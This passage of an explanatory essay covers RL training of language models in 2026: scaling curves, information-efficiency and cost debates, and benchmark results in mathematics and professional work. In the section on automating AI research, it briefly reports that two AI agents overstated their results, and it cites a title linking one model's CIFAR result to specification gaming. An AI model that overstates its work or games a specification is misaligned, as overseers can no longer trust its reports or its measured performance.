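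Pretraining strongly affected how much RL could achieve. The better a model predicted human games, the higher it scored after a given amount of RL, and models that had trained on more games improved faster. The researchers saw the same pattern when they pretrained a billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text, though they could not repeat the analysis of individual moves there. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that basic skills left out of pretraining are hard to teach later, unless the later training lasts about as long as pretraining. It recommends including examples of reasoning in the pretraining text from early on.

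### When a solution is very unlikely

Bringing out an ability is harder to distinguish from adding one when the base model has only a tiny chance of finding a solution. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in a sense every proof is "already there". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They consider their result meaningful because the base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts.

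Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is one in 10 billion. If RL raises the success rate to 90% per step, the chance becomes 35%. The base model could already take each step, but it probably wouldn't have produced the complete solution in a billion attempts. In this case, RL brings out steps that were already there, and for practical purposes this gives the model a new ability to solve the whole problem.

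RL could not train the model to do this from the ten-step problem alone, because no attempt would succeed, but it could do so from shorter problems that use the same steps. The model would solve a two-step problem once in a hundred attempts, and after improving on those it could begin to solve longer ones, as Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search experiment suggests.

A practical test is whether sampling from the base model could feasibly find the solution. If the base model has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem, it is fair to say that training brings out an existing ability, whereas at one in 10 billion it is more accurate to say that training adds one. Bringing out an ability can still be very valuable, because pass@100 counts a success even if the other 99 answers are wrong, and a user who cannot check the answers has no way to pick the right one. Tests with about a thousand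 attempts cannot measure probabilities as small as one in 10 billion, but they can show whether a trained model solves problems that its base model fails on every attempt. Ordinary RL on small models has rarely produced this result, but ProRL and the curriculum method suggest that it is possible.

By the same standard, RL clearly added ability in Go. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network had no skill at the game, even though its random play gave every legal sequence of moves some chance, including one that would beat Lee Sedol. Self-play also made its practice harder as it improved, whereas most of the language models in these experiments were trained on a fixed set of problems for a few hundred steps. The pass@k results therefore show a limit of common training methods, not of RL in general. New theorems proved by AI are a more direct test of whether language models can go beyond their human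 examples, although a new proof may still consist of steps that the base model could already produce.

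## How far had the approach gone by late 2026, and at what cost?

By late 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored nearly perfectly on a test of research-level mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. But two leading models fell far short of matching a recent human idea for training AI. RL had also become expensive after starting as a tiny addition to pretraining, and researchers disagreed about how much more of it developers could afford.

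### Scaling curves for RL

OpenAI's plots for o1 showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of RL compute, but without numbers on the compute axis. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to measure the whole curve, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. This formula fitted the results:

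R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the amount of RL compute, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after that much training.
- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

The curve is S-shaped. In the longest run, B was about 1.7, which means the model has made 76% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Most of the compute in a very long run therefore adds little. The middle of the curve looks much like the straight line in OpenAI's plots.

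The formula also made accurate forecasts. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Using data from its first half, Khatri and colleagues predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, predicted 100% from the same data.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio ρ in GRPO's formula. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much RL compute. Several popular adjustments, such as different ways of normalizing the advantage, mainly changed how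 quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

These forecasts apply to one model trained on one set of problems, and the test problems came from the same collection. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose, but Khatri and colleagues did not try to predict performance in other subjects. A developer can use the formula to choose a recipe and decide when to stop a run, but the ceiling it gives is not a limit on RL in general, since a better base model or harder problems would produce a new curve.

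### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL gives a model very little to learn from. If a model succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether an attempt was right provides this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is at most 1 bit, when p is 50%, however long the attempt is. It falls to 0.47 bits when p is 10% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because an almost certain failure provides little information.

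In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Picking out one token from a large vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails, it is about 3 million times less. Overall, Ord estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

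R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Each attempt's accuracy reward carried at most one bit of information, so together these rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or only about 0.7 megabytes. Even so, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold.

Ord acknowledged that the argument gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters. Developers can also provide more information by giving partial credit. Ord explained RL's success by arguing that the shortage of information limits a model's breadth rather than its depth. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expected reasoning models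 to improve greatly at what developers trained them on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that had appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that the few bits RL provides are all about the goal, while most of the bits from pretraining are noise for any particular task. On this view, RL works because a pretrained model needs only a small, precise change, but it could not teach a model language from scratch, which takes far more information. This would also explain why the game programs, which started from nothing, needed so much practice. Developers now often prepare a model for RL with "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on examples that resemble the RL tasks.

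The essay is explicitly speculative, and some of its evidence is disputed. It claims that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. Shao and colleagues found this in 2024, but Havrilla and colleagues found that imitation worked slightly better. RL also learns from failures, which imitation ignores, so a difference in results need not come from noise. On breadth, the essay largely agrees with Ord. It predicts that RL will dramatically improve performance on the rewarded task but barely change or slightly worsen performance on others. This prediction is too pessimistic about mathematics, programming and science, where controlled studies found substantial transfer.

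### How much more RL could developers afford?

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), used OpenAI's plots for o1 to compare the returns on RL with the returns on test-time compute. Each plot seems to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord estimated that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL. OpenAI's longer curve for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

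RL had still been a bargain because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses a fraction s of the compute used for pretraining, then ten times more RL multiplies the total by:

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Example | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ord's illustrative figure for o1 | × 1.09 |
| 3.75% | R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues | × 1.33 |
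| 10% | Ord's illustrative figure for o3 | × 1.8 |
| 100% | Grok 4, according to a chart from its developer, xAI | × 5.5 |

Ord concluded that developers might be able to afford one more tenfold increase in RL compute, but that scaling RL further would no longer be cheap. After that, he expected most gains to come from letting models think for longer. Unlike training, which developers pay for once, longer thinking adds a cost every time someone uses the model.

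Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but disputes both halves of the forecast. The estimate of 10,000 rests on a few points from plots without numbers on one axis. Better algorithms can also make the line steeper, and the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as fast as plain GRPO. The cost of using a model with a given level of ability also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that costs overall fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* raised the estimate to about 13-fold a year.

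Falling prices help people who want what the best models could do last year, but anyone who wants the newest abilities still pays the initial price. Ord's concern therefore applies mainly to the most capable models.

Readers raised two further objections in the forum discussion of *How well does RL scale?*. The first was that if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would shift to the right but be just as steep. Scarce information can flatten the curve only if it gets scarcer during training, as happens when answers grow longer. The second was that RL raises the level a model can reach however long it thinks, so an older model can't match a newer one just by thinking longer. Ord replied that users would still have to pay for the long answers. Many consumers pay less than a dollar a day, and few could pay a thousand times more. His critic expected customers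 to pay more for models that can complete longer and more valuable tasks.

### Tasks that are cheap to repeat

Compute is useful only if there are suitable tasks to use it on. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run a great many attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point. Programming fits this well, since a thousand agents can each try to add the same missing feature to their own copy of a program.

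Patel used this to explain why models were improving slowly at operating a computer through its screen. The results are easy to check, such as whether an item was ordered, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers instead need copies of popular websites and applications, and people had to do much of the work of building them by hand. Patel also suggested that progress might be slow because models see few good examples of computer use in pretraining and because an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

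He expected AI systems to become good enough at programming to build the copies themselves, which would solve the problem for computer use. He saw no such solution for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. One attempt can take years, and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed. People learn such skills from little experience, whereas models need enormous amounts of practice.

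Developers are betting that practice on many simulated tasks will carry over to work of this kind. Patel considers that an open question, citing a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse on texts longer than those they trained on. Patel reasons that if skill doesn't fully carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office work to building a company. He partly admits that the remark is weak evidence, because it concerns the length of the text, not the difficulty of the work.

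He proposes that models next learn from the work they do for users. In one version, called on-policy self-distillation, a model that has gained experience during a long session serves as the teacher, and the same model without that experience learns to make the teacher's predictions. This needs no verifier and gives feedback on every token, but the model must already be able to learn the right lessons within a session.

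Models got better at using computers soon after Patel's essay. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A task took roughly 40 minutes, down from 75. This is consistent with Patel's prediction, but OpenAI does not say whether it trained the model on copied applications.

### Mathematics

The clearest gains are in mathematics, where answers can be checked and attempts are easy to repeat. In December 2024, o3 set a record of 25% on FrontierMath, which has since added a harder level of research problems called Tier 4. On the revised version, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

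FrontierMath problems have known answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with little human guidance.

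The number of attempts matters because companies had usually announced only successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that this makes the success rate impossible to work out. Outsiders also often don't know how much the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom's own test avoids these problems. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were open in August 2026. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

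The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and problems were different and OpenAI's model may have had a much larger budget. But solving even a small share of open problems is a large advance on the competition mathematics of 2024.

### Research and professional work

Results are weaker when a model has to decide what is worth trying. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and it belongs to the same family as the self-distillation Patel recommends. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both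 overstated their results.

The agents could measure how well each of their methods worked, so a missing verifier can't explain their poor results. Claude Fable 5 did far better on a narrower task, training a small image classifier as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* ranks its result as state of the art. That task has a fixed goal and quick trials, while inventing a training method takes long, expensive trials and a good idea of which ones to run. However, Epoch AI's test used only one human method, and a different one might have been easier to find.

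In professional work, the best models are useful but unreliable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards the organization applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable if it fails an important one.

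OpenAI's own figures show how uneven the improvement was from one model to the next. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| Internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 30.5 | 40.9 |
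| HealthBench Professional | Medical answers | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| Internal design tasks | Design | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The small gains in medicine and design fit the idea that progress is slower where quality is a matter of judgment, but the small gain on DeepSWE does not, because programs are easy to test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar split using Epoch AI's combined indexes. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Differences between models therefore also reflect what each developer chose to work on. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so its gains in those environments are not evidence of transfer from mathematics.

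### How much of the progress is due to RL?

The leading labs don't publish how much of these gains comes from RL and how much from pretraining, tools or test-time compute. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. So the results show what systems trained partly with RL can do, but not how much of that is due to RL.

The software around a model can matter as much as a new generation of training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets the model keep notes as it goes, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,000 to run. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and cost $19,000. If two models are tested with different software, people comparing them could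 easily mistake such a gain for an effect of training.

Prices and token counts give only indirect clues. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the new model used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks and scored two points higher. Gains therefore don't have to come from longer answers. But OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so a task cost about the same. The higher price could mean that the model is larger, in which case pretraining may account for much of the improvement, or it could be a commercial decision.

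The strongest claim for RL comes from outside the labs. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) argue that major gains were coming from more RL compute. Their best example is OpenAI, which they say used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If they are right, OpenAI made 18 months of progress without a new base model. Test-time compute, tools and other kinds of post-training may also have contributed to that progress.

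Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from that of test-time compute in the first reasoning models. He found that RL helped somewhat at a fixed answer length, but that most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. The two effects can't be fully separated, because a model without RL gains much less from the extra length. A lab could separate them further by training one base model with several amounts of RL, then testing every version with the same tools and token limit.
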